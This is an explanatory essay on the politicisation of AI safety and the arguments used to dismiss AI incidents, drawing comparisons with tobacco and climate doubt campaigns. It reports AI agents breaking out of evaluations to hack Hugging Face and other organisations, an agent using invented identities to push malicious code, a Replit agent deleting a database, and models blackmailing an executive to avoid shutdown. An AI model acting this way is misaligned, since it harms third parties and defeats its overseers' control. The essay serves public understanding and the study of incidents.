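# How AI safety became a partisan dispute, and how AI incidents are dismissed

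## What an AI incident is, and what it means to politicise one

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, through malfunction, or by pursuing a task in ways their makers never intended. For years it interested mainly researchers and the frontier companies, the firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general models. By September 2026 reporters were asking the US president about it. That month, the New York Times report *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, by Sanger and Volz, described computer scientists who warned of catastrophe, others who thought the warnings exaggerated, and a government that could barely agree on whether there was anything to worry about.

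Much of the argument over AI safety is about particular events, such as a system deleting a database or breaking into another company's servers. People disagree about what happened and what it means, partly because they use the word "incident" for quite different things.

### Incidents, near misses and test findings

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in the real world in which an AI system caused harm or acted beyond what its operators had authorised. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database, although its instructions had repeatedly told it to change nothing. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.)

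A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, was measuring the hacking skills of several models when one agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented online identities to press a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm, but judged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because avoiding it depended on people being watchful. The event is a near miss because of how it ended, and it is also an incident in the broad sense because the agent had no permission to approach strangers.

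A test finding is unwanted behaviour that shows up in an experiment designed to look for it, with no effect outside the experiment. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. Nobody documented a customer losing data that way. The AISI case also began as a test, but in 10 of its 122 runs the agents acted on the live internet, which made it more than a test finding.

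The Replit and Copilot cases come from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events that staff of the software company Anaconda compiled. In 336 of the records a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those, or 24 per cent, involved harm to a real party. The registry has no count of agents that ran without trouble, so this share is not a failure rate. It also depends on who published, and rose to 40 per cent when the compilers left out the ten websites that had contributed most. Nearly all the harmless records are demonstrations and security disclosures, which researchers publish so that somebody can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it.

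Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. It requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and classes near misses separately as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes both alleged harm and near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with the law. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by realised harm. California's SB 53 goes further in one respect, because its "critical safety incidents" include cases where a frontier model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring,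 even if nobody is injured. The deception must occur outside a test meant to provoke it and must materially raise catastrophic risk. Two people can therefore count the same events honestly and reach different totals.

### Who reports, and what they can see

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, illustrates how evidence about an incident gets divided among different parties. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from end to end. As the victim, the company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which it could use to work out which credentials the agents had touched, but it did not know which model was behind them. Journalists could add little at first. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026)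 relayed the company's post four days later and noted that the company had still not attributed the attack.

The developer had the missing fact. The agents were OpenAI's own, running in an internal evaluation, and according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. A developer has the transcripts, the training data and the model itself, but it may not be able to see the damage on somebody else's servers, and it has an obvious stake in how the incident is reported.

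Outside evaluators can see only what the developer lets them see. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Redwood Research, which also published the report, says it covers 26 June to 13 July, so it cannot show what similar agents did before or after those dates.

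A government institute can get unusual access. AISI, for example, had permission to run models with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, and it held its own complete records. But here it was also reporting on itself. AISI conceded that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it could not tell when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. It declined Scientific American's request for interviews.

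Some AI incident statistics leave out events that no journalist covers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's incident monitor, for example, starts from clusters of news articles, which a language model then sorts. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor sees every sign of harm, and they find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Aviation has long had one. Its international rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). An AI company that voluntarily reports a near miss has no such protection, and press coverage may present the report as proof that the company is reckless or seeking publicity.

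### Politicisation, partisan gaps and party cues

A question is politicised when people come to argue it as a contest between political sides. The term need not imply bad faith, since parties can fairly disagree about who should carry the risks of a technology. Bolsen and Druckman (2015) define the politicisation of science more narrowly, as an actor stressing the uncertainty that all research contains in order to cast doubt on whether scientists agree, typically in pursuit of an agenda. The risk researcher Seth Baum describes a similar idea, "politicised scepticism", which is doubt voiced in public for some purpose other than understanding.

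A fight between politicians over an issue is different from a split among voters. *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* (Chinn, Hart and Soroka, 2020) measures politicisation and polarisation separately in news coverage. Coverage becomes politicised when politicians appear in it more and scientists less, and polarised when the two parties talk about the subject in markedly different ways. The usual measure for voters is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer. The figures below are invented and assume two parties with equal numbers of supporters and no other voters.

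| Invented case | Year | Worried, Party A | Worried, Party B | Worried, all voters | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders start to quarrel, voters stay united | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| | 2 | 61% | 59% | 60% | 2 points |
| Voters divide, overall worry rises | 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| | 2 | 75% | 55% | 65% | 20 points |

In the first case, anyone who followed only the speeches would think the country had split. In the second, supporters of both parties have become more worried, and the gap has opened only because worry grew faster among Party A's supporters. A headline about a 20-point divide would be accurate but would leave out the main change, which is that worry rose in both parties.

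Leaders' quarrels can spread to voters through party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders about what its supporters should think. *Which Parties Can Lead Opinion?* summarises experimental evidence that when a party takes a position, its supporters become more likely to adopt it, out of loyalty or because they infer that it suits their interests, though they do not always follow. The effect's strength varies dramatically by context, as *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) notes. Suspicion weakens the effect. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different texts so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the text. Cues had much less influence when the text implied that lobbyists and campaign donors were behind the party's position.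 A politician's statement about an AI incident is therefore evidence of politicisation among politicians, but polling is needed to find out whether voters followed.

### Four things a dismissal can deny

Someone who dismisses an incident may be denying that it happened, that its stated cause is correct, that it matters much, or that the person reporting it is acting in good faith, and each denial needs different evidence.

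Doubt about whether the event happened is the easiest to resolve, at least where a third party has records. GitHub, where AISI's agent tried to plant its code, confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken the platform's terms of service. Without such records, doubt can be reasonable. Kumar and colleagues admit a record to their registry based on a source and a verbatim quotation, which they say is not independent proof.

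Someone who disputes the cause of an incident accepts that the database is gone or that the code arrived, but blames something other than the model's behaviour, such as loose permissions, a badly written instruction or human intervention. AISI's own account partly supports this kind of objection. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve its task without going beyond the intended scope. But in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

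Someone can accept that an incident happened, and accept what caused it, but still think it matters little. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes roughly this position on the Hugging Face breach. It accepts that an AI model broke out of an evaluation and hacked a partner, but argues that the lasting lessons (isolate whatever executes code, watch your credentials) predate the incident. This is sound advice for people defending networks, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why the model did it, which is a question about a different kind of significance.

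The last denial is aimed at whoever reports the incident. When an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, Sanger and Volz reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, called it a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public". Such a charge may be true, and it is a reason to check the report more closely. But it cannot settle the other three questions, because a company that profits from alarm can still describe a breach accurately, and a sincere witness can be wrong about what caused it.

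### Why incidents invite dispute

Disputes over AI incidents are harder to settle than disputes over plane crashes or chemical spills, partly because developers hold the evidence. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Until developers routinely grant such access, a sceptic can always say that the public has only the company's word, and a worried reader can say that the company is holding back something worse.

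The technology is also unfamiliar to most people who must form a view of it. An experiment described on the London School of Economics politics blog (LSE, 2019) found that party cues had less influence when a policy's ideological meaning was clear than when it was ambiguous. Asked to choose between a sales tax and an income tax, Democratic respondents would follow their party to either side until they were told that sales taxes weigh more heavily on the poor. Few voters can say what it means for an agent to leave its test environment, let alone whether that should worry the left or the right. By analogy, they should be willing to follow their party to either side on AI, and less willing once they are better informed. However, the experiment concerned taxes, and the effect may not be the same size for AI.

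The harm so far is also much smaller than the harm people fear. AISI could identify no real-world damage from its agents. In the same summer Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the effort to keep models in line with human goals), put the risk of mass extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Sanger and Volz. Nobody can confirm or refute such an estimate from an incident's log files. To connect the two, one has to argue that the behaviour will persist as models grow more capable and that safeguards will not keep up. A critic may reject that argument while accepting the whole incident report, and others may find it convincing without the incident.

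A malfunction does not become a public issue by itself. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) treats incidents as failures that come to trouble people, and examines how this happens. In the paper's example, from September 2020, a Twitter user suspected that the site's photo-cropping algorithm favoured white faces, so he posted two tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other. Both times the algorithm centred McConnell. Other users repeated the test with other faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*, newspapers reprinted the screenshots, and Twitter stopped using the algorithm.

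Shaffer Shane identifies three ingredients. First, people passed the images along until a scattered audience was looking at the same hidden feature. Second, the format was a simple test that anyone could repeat and adapt. Third, the test left a record of the algorithm's behaviour, which he calls an inscription, that still looked damning out of context. He offers these as hypotheses from a single case. When he says people "make" trouble, he does not mean that they fake it, since the algorithm really did crop those pictures that way. A defender of Twitter could fairly have objected that two pictures are little evidence of how often it did so, but anyone who doubted the result could also have run the test.

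The public cannot check the agent incidents of 2026 in the same way. People cannot rerun the AISI evaluation, because nobody sells the models in the configuration the institute used, and they cannot replay the attack on Hugging Face. They have to rely on reports. When people cannot repeat a test, they have to decide whether to trust whoever ran it, which leaves more room for arguments about motive than the Twitter users faced.

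### Chronology

- 22 March 2023: open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments
- 30 May 2023: open statement on the risk of extinction from AI
- 30 October 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI
- 29 September 2024: veto of California's SB 1047
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order
- 1 July 2025: US Senate votes down a moratorium on state AI laws
- July 2025: Replit database deletion
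- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53
- 9 July 2026: OpenAI's agents begin to break out of their test environment
- 16 July 2026: Hugging Face discloses the breach
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI's statement on the breach
- 4 August 2026: AISI discloses its incident
- 26 August 2026: METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a global slowdown
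- 3 November 2026: US midterm elections

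## How doubt was spread about tobacco and climate, and the forecast that AI would follow

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort to make a risk look scientifically unsettled so that governments do not regulate it. American cigarette makers developed the method in the 1950s, and oil companies later used it against the science of global warming. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), warned that it could be used next to cast doubt on the risks of AI. Accusing an AI company of following the tobacco playbook makes a historical comparison that can be checked.

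In rough outline, the method begins when an industry learns, often from its own scientists or lawyers, that its product may do harm. The industry pays for research that might suggest otherwise, or publicizes the few scientists who disagree with the rest. It argues that regulators should wait for proof, and takes this argument to officials and the public, who mostly cannot judge the research, rather than to the scientists who can. The method can work without changing any researcher's mind, because a government that thinks the science is unsettled has a reason to wait.

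### The tobacco industry's own papers

In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that new scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026) writes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that they decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly.

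The companies followed the science closely. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, Addison Yeaman, summarised the US Surgeon General's report on smoking for his company in July 1963, before the government released it. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) recounts that staff at Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco also researched the pharmacology of nicotine from 1962 to 1984.

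The best-known statement of the method is in a 1969 Brown & Williamson document, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes. The document says "Doubt is our product" and proposes adding defensive editorial text to cigarette advertisements. Its unnamed author wanted to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease in the public's mind and to establish a controversy, which the author hoped would let the company present what the document calls the real facts about smoking. The document is therefore strong evidence that somebody planned to create doubt, but weaker evidence that the author thought the doubt was unfounded.

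Three years later Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, described the industry's strategy in a memo to the institute's president. In the memo, reproduced in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, he wrote that the industry had used one strategy in litigation, politics and public opinion for nearly twenty years. It involved "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and, according to the passage that SourceWatch quotes, calling for objective research as the only way to settle the question. Panzer called this a "holding strategy". He wrote that it had gained the industry time and won some important battles but had not turned the controversy in its favour, and he proposed something more ambitious.

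In its lawsuit against the tobacco companies, the Department of Justice (2003) accused the Tobacco Institute of denying the link between smoking and disease, discrediting independent scientists and health officials, and advertising the industry's own "scientific" efforts. These were one side's allegations. The companies' internal papers are stronger evidence because they were written for the companies' own use, but outsiders waited a long time to read them. More than forty years after the Plaza meeting, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the Brown & Williamson papers to medical readers, using an anonymous source, documents from Congress and the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco industry documents.

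### What ExxonMobil forecast and what it told the public

Researchers have measured the gap between private knowledge and public statements most carefully for ExxonMobil, the oil company formed by the 1999 merger of Exxon and Mobil. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion pieces) in the *New York Times*. They coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans.

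Doubt is a normal part of science, so they needed a rule for when it stopped being reasonable. They accepted doubt that warming was real as reasonable in documents up to 1990, and doubt that humans were causing it in documents up to 1995. Those are the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reached each conclusion. For example, an internal Exxon paper from 1982 stated that there was not yet unambiguous evidence of warming, which counts as reasonable doubt under this rule.

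Even with that allowance, the documents differed sharply by audience. Among those that took a position, 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt. The advertorials date from 1989 to 2004 and most internal documents are older, but the researchers found the same pattern in the years that overlapped.

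A second study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023), tested how accurate the company's private science had been. It compared 16 temperature projections, found in documents that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists produced between 1977 and 2003, with the warming that followed. Twelve of the projections came from models that the scientists had built or run themselves. Ten of the 16 (63 per cent) were statistically consistent with the observed warming, and other ways of counting put the share as high as 83 per cent.

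They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of assuming temperatures would not change. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one that does no better than assuming no change scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent, against 69 per cent for 18 academic and government projections. The company's average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C for the independent projections.

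The margins of error Exxon stated for its projections are better evidence of what it knew at the time than their accuracy, because an accurate forecast may have been lucky. The margins were about 21 per cent either way, close to the 16 per cent in independent work, and they excluded the possibility that humans were not warming the planet. Yet an Exxon memo of 1988 recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450. Exxon had projected in 1982 a difference of 1.3°C.

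ExxonMobil also paid $30.9 million, up to 2012, to think tanks and researchers who denied aspects of climate change, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

ExxonMobil rejects the charge. It says it has researched climate change openly for nearly forty years and that its critics quote it selectively. It can point to more than fifty peer-reviewed articles, and Supran and Oreskes agree that its scientists advanced the field. They accuse the company of misleading the public, which it could do without suppressing any research. However, their 2017 study has a weakness. It treats Exxon and Mobil as one company even before they merged, so it compares some of Exxon's private papers with Mobil's public advertisements. This problem does not affect the 1988 memo or ExxonMobil's statements after 1999. Supran and Oreskes answered a published critique in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s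 climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). Both have also given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. The record in court is mixed, and New York State lost a case accusing ExxonMobil of defrauding investors over climate risk.

### How climate became a partisan question

Global warming was not a partisan issue among American voters at first. Gallup has asked since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun, and the answers at four dates show how far the parties have moved apart.

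| Year | Republicans saying "already begun" | Democrats saying "already begun" | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 point |
| 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 points |
| 2025 | 31% | 91% | 60 points |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 points |

The first two rows come from sociologist Riley Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views* (2008), the third from Gallup (2025), and the last from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The gap had reached 13 points by 2001, according to Grist's *Poll*.

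Dunlap traces the split to politicians and commentators. Richard Nixon, a Republican, had signed major environmental laws passed by a Democratic Congress. In the 1980s the Reagan administration began to call environmental rules a burden, and after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 1994, the two parties' votes in Congress on the environment visibly diverged. Until the mid-1990s, Democratic voters were typically only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republican voters to want more spending on the environment. The Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut emissions, followed in 1997. Conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked both the evidence for warming and the proposed cuts, Republican leaders became sceptical, and so did Republican voters.

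This order of events is consistent with voters following party cues, though Dunlap says only that it "likely" reflects them, and a poll cannot separate the effect of cues from everything else that happened in those years. Most of the early gap opened because Democrats became more convinced, which complicates the claim that manufactured doubt simply persuaded Republicans. Between 1997 and 2008, the Democratic share rose by 30 points while the Republican share fell by 6.

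The share of Republicans who said that most scientists believe warming is happening rose from 39 to 56 per cent over the same years, while the share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose from 34 to 59 per cent. Better evidence of what experts think may therefore do little to close a partisan gap once people have started to distrust the people who report it.

### Baum's forecast of 2018

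Baum wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, which did not exist at the time. Some researchers thought it could be built and might be catastrophic, and others doubted one or both claims. Baum asked whether somebody might use that doubt for political ends. He distinguished this politicised scepticism from intellectual scepticism, which is meant to help people understand the question better. He conceded that the two are hard to tell apart and that a person can make the same statement from both motives. He took no side on superintelligence, and he accepted that politicised doubt might be correct and might even do good by preventing a harmful regulation.

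Baum named several possible motives. The most familiar was profit, since a company that sells a risky technology gains if people think the risk is unproven. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had expressed doubts about superintelligence, and one observer guessed that Zuckerberg wanted software to seem harmless. Baum acknowledged that this might be conjecture.

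Another motive was to protect the reputation and funding of AI research. Researchers had promised too much before. After a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support, and later disappointments led to more periods of reduced funding, known as AI winters. Researchers who remembered them had reason to play down grand predictions, whatever they thought of the risk.

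The third motive Baum proposed was defending a wider story about the world. He suggested that the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed superintelligence to support a larger argument about human progress, but he had no documentary evidence of Pinker's motives. Baum had a better case against Pinker's claim that he knew of nobody trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason across many domains. Baum's companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), cited a survey that had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university.

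*Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, GCRI's summary of the main paper, reports that people made little political use of doubt about superintelligence, far less than they made of doubt about climate change. Sceptics did not run advertising campaigns, and they mostly did not attack the researchers they disagreed with. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologised after publishing an article with a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. Only two of the 45 projects in the survey dismissed the risks.

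Baum thought a threat to profits would change this. In *October Newsletter*, he saw potential for much more politicised doubt "if government regulation becomes a serious prospect". Shareholder pressure could add to it, although the founders of Facebook and Google held enough votes to resist. He also cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, who mostly shared the views of American liberals but tended to oppose regulation.

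He expected such a campaign, if it came, to work unusually well. Scientists outside the tobacco industry had studied what cigarettes do to the body, but the people who understand AI best are often those building it, who have a direct interest in avoiding restrictions. Many computer scientists were already sincere sceptics, so a company would not need to pay anyone to sound doubtful. Some AI developers also ran the platforms where people get their news. Climate projections rest on physics that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory, but forecasts about superintelligence depend on much less settled ideas about what intelligence is, so the uncertainty would be hard to remove.

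In his companion paper, Baum put preventing false beliefs ahead of correcting them, because they are hard to dislodge. He described experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that no such chemicals had been there. They accepted the correction when asked about it, but still blamed the chemicals when they explained the fire. If AI incidents work the same way, people could keep relying on a mistaken first account of an incident, whether alarming or reassuring, after it had been corrected.

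### How the forecast compares with 2025 and 2026

The condition Baum named has been met. In July 2025 the US Senate voted on whether to block state AI laws, and that September California enacted SB 53. The tone has also changed. Etzioni apologized for a single quotation, while David Sacks attacked the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon's public warning. President Trump has compared AI risk with global warming, an issue on which the parties already disagree.

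These facts fit the forecast, but they do not show that anyone manufactured doubt. The cases against the tobacco industry and Exxon rest on internal papers that could be compared with public statements. Making the same charge about AI would require evidence that somebody organised the doubt, and the strongest evidence would be that they privately believed the warnings. A politician who mocks a warning in public may simply think it is wrong.

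The comparison fits some technology companies better on harm that people say has already occurred. In a lawsuit in March 2026 over the claim that social media products are addictive by design, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products. Kayser-Bril sees this as the old demand for more research. But a defendant is entitled to say that the evidence is weak, and the case was not about AI risk.

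The comparison is harder to apply to AI because the companies raise the alarm themselves. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, whereas no cigarette maker publicly warned that its product might end civilisation. Kayser-Bril argues that the companies' warnings are a new strategy with the same purpose. He says executives used talk of future catastrophe to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He points out that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules for companies moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

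Baum had written earlier that AI companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. But Kayser-Bril cites no internal document showing that they did, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they agreed on a plan. Historians relied on internal documents to establish what the cigarette makers had done, and by that standard Kayser-Bril's case remains a suspicion.

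Other critics also treat alarm about AI as political. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the idea of a hostile superintelligence a quasi-political forecast that came from "corridors of power" and owes little to scientific consensus. A position paper from AlgorithmWatch, the group that published Kayser-Bril's article, argues that such ideas attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and its political allies. Both criticisms concern who benefits from the warnings, not whether they are correct.

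The science is also less settled on AI than on climate. Supran and Oreskes could take from the IPCC a date after which doubt about global warming was no longer reasonable, and could test old forecasts against measured temperatures. It is hard to name such a date for the claim that AI may cause a catastrophe. In 2018, Baum found no expert consensus on superintelligence and thought one was less likely to form than on climate. By Supran and Oreskes's standard, much of today's doubt about extinction from AI would count as reasonable. But it is not reasonable to doubt that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because both companies have confirmed it.

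### When the doubter is sincere

The tobacco comparison can also be unfair to people who sincerely doubt the risks of AI. Many AI specialists do not share the worries of AI safety researchers, and treating them all like tobacco executives would dismiss much of the available expertise because of where those specialists work. The charge against cigarette makers was supported by expert consensus and a record of deception, and the AI field has neither. Baum's point about conflicts of interest still holds, since people who build AI stand to lose from regulation, but that alone does not make them wrong.

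Doubt about AI does not always help the industry. A cigarette maker could question the link with cancer without disparaging its cigarettes, but an AI company that plays down the danger by saying its models are weak also undermines its own sales pitch. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, written by an artist for Tech Policy Press, calls the technology fragile and "hopelessly stupid". In the policy and legal discussions the artist has witnessed, people who raise such concerns apologise for sounding like sceptics, and the apology seems to gain them credibility.

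Baum advised honest sceptics to think about who might use their words, and to turn down speaking invitations from hosts who wanted to use their doubts as a political tool. The same advice would help people who give warnings, since a company or a party can use a sincere warning for its own purposes just as easily.

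## The arguments used to dismiss an AI incident

A dismissal should be judged against the facts of the incident, because a sceptic's sincerity doesn't settle whether the sceptic is right. Five arguments recur in the disputes of 2025 and 2026: that the test was contrived, that people had misconfigured the system, that it was an ordinary fault described in human terms, that the harm was trivial, and that earlier alarms came to nothing. Each is sometimes correct. Critics also say that the people raising the alarm profit from it, or that a political party or foreign power is behind it, but neither claim addresses what the AI system did.

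### The test was contrived

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email. Some messages discussed shutting Claude down, and others revealed that an executive was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the company dropped the plan to shut it down. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. In June, after Anthropic had run the same test on other developers' models, Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

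David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, attacked the blackmail experiment in an April 2026 television interview, which Fox Business covered in *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. According to AllMind AI's summary, he argued that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to engineer the result, and that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use.

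He argues that the behaviour appeared only under conditions that researchers had built, and that such conditions do not occur in ordinary use. If both claims are true, the experiment gives no reason to expect blackmail from an office assistant. Anthropic had conceded much of this a year earlier. In a write-up that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces, the company said it knew of no real-world case. It also called a harsher version of the test, in which the model could let the executive die, "extremely contrived".

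The point about the 200 revisions is a good one. If researchers rewrite a scenario until a model misbehaves, the final rate partly depends on how long they kept rewriting, so 96 per cent is not the chance that Claude will blackmail a customer. Anthropic had also reported in May 2025 that the model generally preferred ethical ways of protecting itself when they were available.

A contrived test can still establish that a behaviour is possible. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* makes this case, and adds that such similar rates across every major developer's models point to a real phenomenon. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scenario that supplies a secret and a single use for it resembles the first half of a thriller, and models trained on much the same text might all finish the story the same way. But that explanation would hardly reassure someone about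 to give such a model access to a real inbox, since the model would still send the threatening email.

The argument is therefore effective against claims about how often models blackmail people, but much less effective against the claim that a company should not rely on a model's restraint alone. Anthropic treated the behaviour as real enough to correct, and in May 2026 it announced that it had fixed the problem (Fortune, 2026).

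### People misconfigured the system

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) accepts that the Hugging Face breach happened but disputes OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI described models so capable that they had broken out of a test. Klonick writes that they "escaped because someone left the door open". In her account, OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed someone else to the consequences. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

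Some people dismiss an AI incident by arguing that it would not have happened without a human error, so the error alone explains it. The error is often necessary for the incident, but other causes can be necessary too. For example, a burglary through an unlocked door requires both a careless owner and a burglar.

The argument is sound when a well-behaved system would have done the same harm. For example, an evaluator might mean to give an agent a practice server to attack but type in the address of a real one. Any agent that followed its instructions would then attack the real server, so retraining the model would not fix the problem.

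Misconfigured tests may have contributed to some of the breaches of 2026. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anthropic partly blamed misconfiguration. Its models' three breaches, the earliest of them in April, occurred during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

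A developer's claim that a configuration error caused an incident carries weight because the developer has the configuration files. But it also has a reason to prefer this explanation, since a setting is easier to correct than a model's tendencies. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know what the instructions said about permitted targets and what the agents did once they saw signs that a target was real. AISI did part of this check in its own case when it separated the runs with a faulty prompt from the rest.

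Klonick emphasizes the cause because it affects the remedy. The day after OpenAI's statement, two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed a bill that would require large AI companies to build a way to shut down their systems. She thinks the bill treats the problem as a machine that is too powerful. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards and liability for harm to third parties. Those measures would be useful even if the models were as dangerous as OpenAI implied, so her proposals are better supported than her account of the cause.

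### It was an ordinary fault described in human terms

Security specialists who studied the Hugging Face breach found that the agents had mostly used old techniques that any capable human team would use. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Kyle Ryan of the start-up Pensar, who called it "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Hugging Face's monitoring had connected the activity and recognised an attack, but did not alert a human urgently enough. Ryan was impressed that the agents kept going for four and a half days, even though most of what they tried failed.

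In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open", but he was speaking only of accounts on other services that the agents had used along the way. At Hugging Face itself, according to OpenAI, the agents combined exposed credentials with weaknesses they discovered in the company's systems.

Critics also argue that if an event consists of familiar faults, words such as "decided" and "wanted" add only drama. In a strict version of this argument, a Bluesky user named Archer told Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action" (*A big week for AI denialism*). METR examined the prompts given to the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The prompts specified one method and warned that any other approach would fail. The goal of passing the test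 came from the prompt, but the attack on Hugging Face went against the prompt's instructions.

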